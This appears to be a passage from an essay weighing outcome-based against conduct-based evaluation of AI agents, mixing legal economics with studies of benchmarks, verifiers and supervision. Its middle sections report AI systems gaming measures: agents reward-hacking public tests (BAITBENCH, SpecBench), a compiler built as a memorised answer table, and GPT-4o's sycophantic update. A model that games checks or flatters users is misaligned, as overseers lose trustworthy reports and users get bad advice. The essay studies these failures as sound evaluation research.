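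Evidence from newer models is less direct. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 of them on a task in which an agent chooses between two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs of each tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key condition, an agent had sensibly used the better tool, but the tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log, then chose a tool for the next run.

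The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading such a lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Both groups knew about the failure and had the same log, so the lesson caused the difference. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. A lesson written after the worse tool happened to succeed did not noticeably lead models to choose it.

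The bad luck clearly affected the next decision for six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The effect was small or absent for the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Writing a lesson includes a verdict on what the agent should have done, although it is not the same as grading conduct. The instructions partly caused that verdict, because after a failure the model had to suggest ways to recover, which assumes that something needs to change. When Nakayashiki used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed changing, the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. A reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced it to 7.5%. A similar warning had made no difference to the students in the drawbridge experiment.

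Other people's opinions can also distort a verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge checked a database directly, confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 records as instructed, and scored the run 0.99. When the judge also received a false warning presented as an expert's, it confirmed the same facts but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run.

Evaluators of AI have a remedy for outcome bias that courts lack. They can cut off the transcript at the moment of the action and give it to a judge that cannot know what followed. This works only if the choice of transcripts does not reveal the result, as it would if developers sent the judge only failures. The judge also loses whatever it could have learned about the risk from the result, which matters most when the evaluator knew little about the risk beforehand.

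## Judging an AI system by its consequences

An evaluator who grades the refund agent by results has to find out whether the 100 left the company's account, whether the agent's action caused this, and whether the money reached someone entitled to it. He does not have to decide whether the agent should have checked the customer's identity. He does have to decide when to stop looking, because if the customer was an impostor, the real one may not complain for six weeks, and until then a wrong refund looks the same in the records as a right one.

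### Results that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check an AI system's output immediately. A proof checker, for example, checks that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. An evaluator can use one without having studied the field or knowing how anyone might have found the proof. He doesn't need to wait for consequences, because a valid proof stays valid. He only has to make sure that the AI proved the statement he wanted.

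Test suites do something similar for software. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug or request that programmers had already dealt with in an open-source project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether a change has broken something else. The AI sees neither set, and it succeeds only if every test passes.

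Evaluators can settle causation better than a court can, because they can run the program without the AI's change, while a court has to imagine what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. With a test database, they can likewise start from a known copy, let the agent work, and compare the final state with the one they expected.

Developers also use such checks to train models, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each answer and returns the reward, so nobody has to label individual steps. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with driving the recent progress of reasoning models.

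Somebody still had to know how to do the task, or at least what the finished work looks like. The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the programmers who fixed the original problems. Reusing the tests saves work, since a programmer writes each one once and a computer can then grade any number of attempts with it.

### Feedback after the event

No program can check whether a chatbot gave a shopper good advice, because that depends on what he buys and whether it suits him. Developers often ask people to rate answers instead, and train the system to produce answers that earn high ratings. Someone who rates advice as soon as he gets it has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced his prediction.

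Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Let s be the fact that matters, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let U(s) be what buying it is then worth to the customer. In simplified form, an immediate rating follows

Σ b(s)U(s),

where b(s) is the probability the customer gives to each possibility after talking to the chatbot. A rating after simulated hindsight follows

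Σ P(s)U(s),

where P(s) comes from a simulator that has not read the chatbot's answers.

Suppose a television has a 20% chance of being 8K, and buying it is worth 1 to a customer if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't. A chatbot that falsely claims to be sure leaves him 90% confident, so he buys it and gives a rating of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest chatbot leads him to buy nothing, which is worth 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the false claim. If the rating instead comes from a simulator that correctly puts the chance at 20%, the false claim scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is lower than the honest chatbot's 0.

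A simulated consequence is a prediction, however, and can be wrong. The honest answer still scores higher if the simulator puts the chance at 40%, but at 60% the false claim earns 0.2 and again scores higher. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot's answers do not affect the simulator's errors, so it has no incentive to distort them. That is a real protection, but a chatbot can still benefit from a forecast that was too optimistic to begin with.

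Researchers trained small Llama models, made by Meta, to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, but the customer could not. During training, a larger Llama model played the customer and simulated what happened next. When the shopping chatbot learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of customers' choices fell below zero.

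The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each one of ten shopping tasks with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

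| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

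The first ratings barely distinguish the two chatbots, and slightly favour the worse one. The evaluator needed to know the outcome, although that knowledge distorts judgments of conduct. But the outcome was easy to simulate in this case, because the relevant fact was listed in a table and a buyer would notice the problem as soon as he switched the television on. Simulating the outcome of career advice would require forecasting years of other people's decisions. Liang and colleagues accept that long, multi-stage processes will need a more elaborate simulation.

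### Tests that reject the right answer

Even automated tests can give the wrong result. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 that seemed sound. It later audited 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

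In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to change how a program draws diagrams of code. Its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that nobody had requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

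The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because a model kept failing them. It implies about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, plus any among the problems OpenAI did not audit. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now carries the label "Flawed".

A test that requires `get_annotation` is really a standard of conduct, because the AI can pass only by solving the problem the way the original programmer did. Programmers can easily make this mistake, because they write tests to check their own change and have no reason to consider how someone else might have made it.

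Some passes were misleading too. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, which means those tasks were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. The code worked, as the tests indicated, but an evaluator would be wrong to infer that the model could do as well on a problem that was not in its training data.

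OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the benchmark's public tasks. If 30% of those are broken, these models must have passed some of the broken ones, because solving every sound task would only have brought them to 70%.

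The second audit also found the opposite fault, tests that let incomplete work through. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review put it at 4.1%. People tend to notice an overly strict test because good solutions keep failing it, but they have no reason to look again when incomplete work passes a lax one.

### What the tests leave out

A patch (a proposed change to a program) can pass sound tests and still be bad. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. Some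 rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

That adjustment was large. METR also gave the maintainers human patches that the same projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. So the study shows that the tests missed a good deal, but it is little help in predicting how current systems would do.

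Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' question. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria for tasks in their own projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to score anything. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks test whether the patch changes only what it needs to, and whether the AI's own tests fail on the old, faulty code. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another AI model adapts the tests to the names each solution uses.

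In one task, the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through it, and sent the remaining lines to the same place by the old route. The user would see the same text. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer would not accept the change until this was fixed, although no test of the program's current behavior could have detected it.

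Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds criteria for thoroughness. If a user reports a fault in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same fault, a good programmer fixes both without being told. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release (45.5%), and Kimi K3 had the lowest of the eight models in the main comparison (17.7%). The two had scored 54.6% and 44.2% on the previous version, so most of the difference between them did not show up under the less demanding criteria.

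Judging a patch by whether a maintainer would merge it brings back much of the burden that automatic tests had removed. The maintainer has to know how a competent programmer would have done the job, which is close to knowing what due care required. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare, so the 150 tasks in the first version took over 6,000 hours. Once written, the criteria can be used to grade many models, so the work is spread over more decisions than the work behind a court's finding about one driver.

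Maintainers also miss things. While checking the new tasks, an AI agent found a security flaw in code that a project's maintainers had already accepted, and Cognition reported it to them.

### When users like what harms them

Sometimes an evaluator cannot observe harm and measures something related to it instead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when one such substitute began to influence GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, more strongly. An update released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

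The training already combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that things went well. Someone who asks whether to send an angry letter may give a thumbs-up because he is delighted to hear that he should, and only later regret sending it. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledges that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

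The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good for them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision. In this case, people who looked at the model's behaviour sensed a problem that the measurements did not show, even though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

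### Systems that exploit the measure

The courier in the lane pays only for harm that somebody traces to him. Suppose he can spend 10 a year removing the evidence, so that the neighbour traces only a quarter of the damage. If he also stops taking care, he expects to pay 25 in damages, for a total of 35, compared with 65 if he drives carefully and hides nothing. He saves money because the court measures only a quarter of the harm he does, but the total cost to society rises from 65 to 110.

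Reward hacking works similarly, except that the system need not intend to hide anything. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents data and asked them to build a model that scored as well as possible on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised this score but was useless on a hidden test.

In one task, each row of data belonged to a particular user or device. The number to predict depended partly on a general pattern and partly on an amount specific to that user. The same users appeared in the public test, so an agent could look up each user's past results instead of finding the pattern. The hidden test contained only new users, who had no past results to look up.

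Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was 82.5% in the task with the repeated users, but 16.3% in a task where the labels were random and an honest agent had to report that it had found nothing. A third judge, from a different developer than any of the agents, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

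"Cheating" may be too strong a word for half of these runs, in which the agent was instructed only to maximise the public score. In the other half, the instructions also warned against relying on repeated users, duplicated data and similar shortcuts. The rate was 60.2% without the warning and 54.0% with it. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Prasad and colleagues checked the hacked runs and found that most agents had usually recognised the shortcut or questioned the method as they worked.

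These agents are no longer the newest, and the tasks were designed to elicit exploits, so 57% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on different tasks with more natural opportunities for exploits, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 88% without making the agents less successful. Making a measure harder to exploit may therefore work better than telling the system not to exploit it.

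Hidden tests are one way to do that. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build large programs, such as databases and compilers, using visible tests of each feature. They then ran hidden tests that used several features together, as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but on the largest programs the gap between visible and hidden results reached 100 percentage points in the worst case. One agent's compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but this overstates it, because an agent that tries and fails to make two features work together also produces a gap. An evaluator who sees only the visible results can't detect either failure.

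A faulty measure is more dangerous in training than in a single test, because training repeats whatever the measure rewards. Researchers disagree about how much more dangerous it is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that training tolerates a checker with up to 20% noise, and another that training amplifies even a trace of hacking. In the paper's experiments, two repairs to a checker removed the same number of errors, but the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the error rate alone whether a checker is safe to train on. Random errors in damages do not change how careful a courier is if they average out, but a model can learn to produce the particular wrong answers that a checker regularly accepts.

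*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what a developer observes during this kind of training, including the rewards, is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct ones. The paper proposes auditing some answers by other means and using the results to correct the training. In its experiments, auditing only part of the output reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. But an audit requires a person or system that can recognise a correct answer when the checker can't.

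### Harm that the measurement misses

An evaluator can miss some harm by stopping too soon. Skipping the identity check saves the refund agent's employer 1 per request but costs it an expected 2 in refunds to impostors. Suppose half of the defrauded customers complain within a month and the rest within three months. An evaluator who stops on the first day sees only the saving. After a month he sees a loss of 1, which cancels the saving. After three months he sees the full loss of 2 and can tell that the check was worthwhile.

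Measuring for longer would fix this, but the agent would keep paying impostors in the meantime unless somebody suspended it. The verdict may also arrive too late to be useful, because developers replace their systems quickly. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a two-year study would probably describe a system that few people still used. And the longer the evaluator waits, the more other causes they have to separate from the AI's advice.

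Harm spread thinly over many people is easier to measure if the study includes enough of them. Suppose a shopping assistant's bad advice costs each customer an average of $1 a year, while customers' annual spending varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of $50. No customer could notice the loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need to compare about 39,000 customers who use the assistant with 39,000 who don't. A developer with millions of users can do that, but an outside evaluator probably can't. Nobody can do it once everyone uses the assistant, because no comparison group is left.

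A larger sample does not reveal harm that the evaluator is not recording. In the shopping study, buyers learned whether their product was suitable, but people who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told one of them that no television met his requirements, he would have gone away satisfied. Similarly, the refund agent could refuse an honest customer who then gives up. The database would show that no money had left the account, just as it does when the agent stops an impostor.

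An evaluator can uncover much of this harm by investigating cases that nobody has complained about. He could pick one refusal in every hundred at random and investigate it thoroughly. This would also let him estimate how much harm normally goes undetected, which a court would need to know before multiplying damages. But he has to know what to look for, because someone investigating wrongful refusals will not discover that the agent has been making customers anxious.

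Measuring irreversible harm after it happens can show what went wrong, but it doesn't repair the damage. If the action can be simulated, an evaluator can measure the danger first by running an agent on a copy of a hospital's records and restoring the copy whenever the agent deletes it. To be 95% confident that the chance of deletion is below one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without a deletion. The result would apply to the real records only if the agent behaved the same way with them. When no realistic simulation is possible, the evaluator has to use what is known beforehand to decide whether to allow the action, which is a conduct judgment.

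## Choosing which judgment to ask of an AI's overseers

An evaluator who only measures consequences still needs someone to work out how the AI should behave. Under strict liability, the courier works out how to behave because he knows his own costs and risks and wants to keep his money. An AI system in training may have neither that knowledge nor anything to lose.

### Who does the calculation

The argument for leaving the calculation to the injurer also applies well to a company that runs an AI system and pays for the harm it does. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds and must compensate every customer whose refund goes to an impostor. The shop can find out how much staff time an identity check takes and how many requests are fraudulent. It can also choose remedies that someone evaluating the agent's steps might never consider, such as capping refunds at 50 or replacing the model.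 Nobody outside the shop needs to know which remedy is best. The argument is weaker if the shop cannot change the agent or pay for the losses, or if customers seldom discover who caused their loss.

A model that learns from scores, by contrast, may not know how common impostors are, and a low score does not take away anything it already valued. Instead, the score partly determines what the model ends up pursuing. A courier who pays only 500 for a bicycle worth 1,000 takes too little care, but he will fold in his mirrors again once the court corrects the award. A model trained on a faulty score may keep its bad habits until somebody retrains it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewards for results alone can teach a model to rely on memorised patterns and superficial cues, while rewards for steps can teach it to write long, unnecessary chains of reasoning.

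Training can still discover things that the evaluator didn't know. If it reinforces whatever scored well over many attempts, the refund agent may learn that checking identities is worthwhile. But this works only if the score includes the cost of checking as well as the losses it prevents, because the agent spends its employer's time. If the evaluator counts only losses to impostors, the agent will learn to check even a customer who has just logged in with a code from his phone, although that check costs more than it saves. Refusing every refund would score just as well. The evaluator therefore has to put a price on staff time and on honest customers turned away. A strict-liability court doesn't have to find the equivalent facts about the courier, because he already bears the cost of his own care.

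A capable model that has finished training falls in between. If it is instructed that a wrong refund costs 100 and a check costs 1, it may have enough knowledge of fraud to decide sensibly whom to check. But it doesn't bear the loss if it decides badly, so its employer has to rely on its training to make it follow its instructions.

### Learning care from results alone

An agent that takes ten steps and receives one score at the end gets much less feedback than one scored on each step. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that rewards for results are reliable if the checker is trustworthy, but they do not show which steps helped. A model that grades steps gives more detailed but less reliable guidance.

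Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether the coarser feedback makes learning fundamentally harder. They considered a fixed set of recorded runs, each with only a total score. Their learner assigns each step a score so that the sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals. It can then use the step scores to predict how well a new policy (a way of choosing actions) would perform.

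Let n be the number of recorded runs, T the number of steps in each, and G the number of scoring rules the learner considers. Jia and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted average total is no more than a constant times

√(T³ · C · ln(G/δ) / n).

Quadrupling the number of runs therefore halves the error bound. If runs become twice as long, the learner needs about eight times as many of them to keep the same bound.

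C measures how well the recorded runs cover what the new policy would do. For each action in each situation, divide how often the new policy would take that action by how often it occurs in the records. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose each run contains ten separate refund requests. The old agent checked identities at random, half the time, and the new one always checks. Each check appears in half the records, so C is 2. A simpler analysis would have required the records to cover whole runs, which would replace the 2 with 1,024, because only one recorded run in 1,024 contains all ten checks.

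Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, except for factors that grow as a power of the run's length. They suspect that any gap in practice comes from the algorithms. Fan and colleagues' judge fits this conclusion, since it learned to find wrong steps in mathematical solutions from final answers alone.

The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. C is small in the refund example because the tenth request looks the same whatever the agent did with the first nine. But when each fragment of text counts as an action, the situation includes everything the model has written so far. Reaching the tenth request after nine checks is then rare, and C rises to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Standard guarantees for learning from step scores also depend on C, so the two kinds of supervision may still be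 equally hard, but that is of little practical help if both need an enormous number of runs.

The theorem also requires each total to equal the sum of the correct step scores. If skipping a check is bad because impostors sometimes collect the money, the totals have to include those losses. When customers complain only after scoring has ended, the totals omit the losses, and more runs will not recover them. The theorem also does not compare the effort of grading a result with that of grading ten steps.

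The proof covers only learning from runs already collected. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that gathers its own runs. They again found that totals are almost as good as step scores under a coverage condition. But they also constructed two-step tasks where the number of runs needed grows with d² when the learner sees step scores and exponentially with d when it sees only totals, where d is the number of features that determine the reward. They also showed that a learner can get stuck if it first estimates the step scores and then uses those estimates to decide what to explore, because it may never visit the situations that would correct them.

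Jia and colleagues also examined the common practice of scoring a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from it. They proved that rewarding this score can teach the wrong behaviour, while rewarding the improvement in it does not. Suppose a problem takes two steps. An easy opening leads to the right answer 60% of the time whatever comes next. A hard opening guarantees success if the right second step follows, but it leads to the right answer only 10% of the time because the model that completes the solution usually chooses the wrong second step.

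The easy route scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the hard route with the right second step scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Training on these scores therefore rewards a 60% chance of success more than a certainty. If the evaluator instead rewards each step for how much it raises the chance of success, the hard route scores 0.4 more than the easy one, which is the true difference in their chances of success.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states more generally that step rewards reliably lead to the best results only if every action that maximises them also maximises the final result. An evaluator who awards a point for each identity check violates this condition when the customer has just proved who he is. But meeting the condition is useful only if the evaluator has measured the final result properly.

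### When nobody knows the right action

Employers sometimes pay for results because they can't tell what their employees ought to be doing. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) gives the example of a construction firm with projects in Canada and Armenia. The firm knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells the manager there what to do, checks that he does it and pays him a salary. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there make the decisions and ties his pay to the project's profits.

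In Prendergast's simplest model, a worker can do one of two activities. He knows what each would yield, while the firm knows only that both yields vary around the same average with standard deviation σ. If the firm assigns an activity, it gets the average yield. If the worker picks the better one, it gets σ/√π more on average, or about 0.56σ. He will do so only if his pay depends on output, which costs more to measure than effort. Leaving aside the worker's slight personal preference for one activity, paying for output is worthwhile if

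σ/√π > m_y − m_e,

where m_y is the cost of measuring output and m_e the cost of monitoring effort. If output costs 10 more to measure, σ has to exceed about 17.7. With three activities to choose from, the threshold falls to about 11.8, because the best of three beats the average by more than the best of two.

Prendergast uses the model to explain why firms often pay for results where results are least predictable. Older theory implied the opposite, since performance pay exposes workers to more risk there. In three studies of sharecroppers, farmers kept a larger share of the crop when returns were riskier, and in three of five studies of franchising, it was more common in riskier settings. The evidence on executives was mixed. These correlations fit the model but do not rule out other explanations.

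Much like the firm in Armenia, an evaluator of an AI that searches for new proofs may have no idea which approach will work. The manager in Armenia already knows which decisions are profitable, but a model in training may have to learn what works through thousands of attempts.

The argument also depends on a reliable measure of output. Prendergast shows that the conclusion can reverse if results are easier to distort in unfamiliar settings. A surgeon whose pay depends on his patients' death rate has a reason to turn away the riskiest ones. His colleagues would probably notice if he did this with appendectomies, but not with experimental operations. An evaluator who cannot recognise good conduct may also be unable to recognise a faked result. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because a program can check them.

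### Penalising acts and penalising harm

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes legal controls by when they operate. The law can prevent an act, penalise it whether or not harm follows, or penalise only the harm. Similarly, a developer can deny the refund agent access to the payment system, lower its score whenever it skips an identity check, or lower its score only when an impostor gets the money.

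Like Cooter, Shavell favours penalties for harm when the authority knows little about which acts are dangerous, since harm is evidence of danger. But these penalties may have to be much larger than penalties for the act to work. Suppose an act is worth 50 to someone and has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 of harm. A penalty for the harm deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 costs him 50 on average. If he is sure to be penalised for the act, he can be deterred even if he has only 50 to lose.

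A model in training cannot run out of money, and the developer can make the penalty for causing harm as large as he likes. But a rare harm may never occur during training, so the penalty may never apply. If skipping a safeguard causes a disaster once in 10,000 runs, and the model skips it in all 1,000 training runs, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster occurs and training does nothing to discourage the skipping, whereas a penalty for skipping the safeguard would apply in every run.

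Penalising acts requires somebody to decide which acts are bad and to watch for them. Shavell observes that safety regulators limit this burden by choosing rules they are confident about and can easily check. They require a hotel to install sprinklers, but do not usually regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement. Liability for fires gives the owner a reason to deal with the wood, since having sprinklers does not generally protect him from being sued.

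Evaluators could divide the work in the same way. They could require an identity check, which a program can verify, and judge the agent's conversations with customers by their results. Prevention also takes little effort in some cases and an absurd amount in others. Shavell contrasts a fence around a reservoir with a police officer sitting beside every driver. Limiting an agent's permissions is like building the fence, while having a person approve every message it sends is more like hiring the officers.

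### The same runs, graded twice

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of judgment directly in *CXBENCH*. They had seven AI models each handle 120 customer requests in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, with another model playing the customer. They graded the result and conduct of each of the 840 runs separately.

| Grader | What the researchers gave it | What it checked |
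|---|---|---|
| Program for results | The customer's goal, the true facts of the case and the final records | Whether the records showed the right result |
| Program for conduct | The rules for the task and the log of the run | The order of steps, the agent's permissions, and whether the request filed matched the one the customer had confirmed |
| AI judge for conduct | General grading instructions, a checklist for the task, and the log with its context | Matters of language, such as required notices and unjustified promises |

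To grade conduct, the researchers extracted 55 obligations from regulatory materials by hand and merged them into 53 rule cards. Each card states when the obligation applies, what the agent must do and what evidence to look for in the log. Five software engineers wrote, reviewed or tested the AI judge's instructions, and three of them also reviewed the rules. Grading results also required knowledge, because the program compared the records with facts that only the simulated customer knew at the start. In a real service, an evaluator would have to get those facts from the customer.

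The agent got the right result in 582 runs (69%), but its conduct was also acceptable in only 116 of them. In the other 466, or 55% of all runs, it failed on conduct. Acceptable conduct with a wrong result seems to be rare. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4 had only one such run out of 120.

In one insurance case, the agent filed the right request, with details the customer had confirmed, but never checked whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to do so. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right result, but only 6% passed on both result and conduct. Grading conduct also separated models with equal results. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each reached the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed on both in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 13.3%.

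These figures depend heavily on the AI judge, which was the only grader to object in 329 of the 466 cases. One of the engineers reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini and agreed with the judge on 106 of them, supporting 83 of its 87 failing verdicts but only 23 of its 33 passing ones. The judge therefore seems to have been slightly too lenient. It might be less accurate on new runs, since Yu and colleagues had used these to refine it.

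The verdicts on conduct also depend on what the rules demand. Normally the agent prepared a request and the surrounding software filed it. When GPT-5.4 could file requests itself, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but the share was 18.3% when the researchers left out the checks on how requests were filed. Another rule, which agents broke in 47 of the 466 runs, required them to read a summary of the insurance policy before checking the caller's authority. Yu and colleagues took that order from an institution's workflow, not from the regulations. An agent that reversed it may have harmed nobody.

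The 466 runs were therefore not necessarily harmful, but some of the omissions could matter later. If a bank requires customers to confirm an error report in writing, American regulations oblige it to tell them and give them the address. An agent that omits this notice leaves the same dispute record as one that gives it, and the customer may not learn of the omission until much later. The test ended with the conversation, so it cannot show whether the verdict on conduct or the verdict on the result better predicts harm.

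### What each kind of review costs

This invented example compares the time each judgment takes. An AI system completes 1,000 runs, and 20 of them cause harm. Reviewing the conduct in a run takes 5 minutes, checking a result takes half a minute, and tracing a harm to its cause takes an hour.

| Method | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Review conduct in every run | 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 |
| Check every result and trace each harm | 1,000 × 0.5 + 20 × 60 | 1,700 |
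| Check results, trace harms and review conduct in the harmful runs | 1,700 + 20 × 5 | 1,800 |

Measuring consequences takes about a third as much time as reviewing every run, mainly because harm is rare. The two methods would take the same time if tracing each harm took 225 minutes, or if tracing still took an hour but 75 of the 1,000 runs did harm. Reviewing every run becomes faster if it takes less than 1.7 minutes per run. An AI judge could easily manage that, but the organisation would then have to worry more about the judge's mistakes than about the time it takes.

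The conduct review adds only 100 minutes, but looking at the harmful runs alone can be misleading. Suppose the agent skipped the identity check in all 20. If it usually makes the check, this suggests that skipping it caused the losses, but if it never does, the harmful runs are no different from the rest in that respect. The evaluator can find out by reviewing 100 randomly chosen harmless runs, which brings the total to 2,300 minutes. If the reviewer receives all 120 transcripts in random order, each cut off before the result, hindsight cannot distort the verdicts.

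These totals exclude the harm and the work of writing rules and building tests. Measuring consequences lets all 20 harms happen. Reviewing every action before it takes effect might prevent some of them, but it takes 3,200 minutes more than the 1,800-minute mixture. If a reviewer costs 30 an hour, the extra time costs 1,600. If each harm is a wrong refund of 100, the review must prevent at least 16 of the 20 to pay for itself. If each harm is the permanent loss of a patient's medical records, preventing one may justify the extra cost.

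### Five questions

An organisation choosing between the two judgments can ask the following questions in order.

1. Can the harm be undone? If not, somebody should judge the action before it takes effect, or the developer should make the action impossible. If the harm is easy to repair, measuring consequences may be enough.

2. Will anyone see the harm in time? Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a week, 2% of them from impostors, and the real customers take six weeks to complain. The agent will have paid about 120 impostors before the first complaint arrives. Harm that appears quickly favours measurement. Harm that appears slowly favours judging conduct in the meantime, and using the complaints later to correct the standard.

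3. Can the evaluator trace the harm to what the system did? A complete log and a way to rerun the task without the AI favour measurement. If many other things could have caused the same loss, or if tracing costs more than reviewing every run, judging conduct is the better choice.

4. Does anyone know what good conduct is? If experts agree on it and can recognise it, an evaluator can judge conduct. If nobody knows, the evaluator should measure results, provided that the system cannot easily fake them. If people are sure of only a few safeguards, the evaluator can require those and judge everything else by its results.

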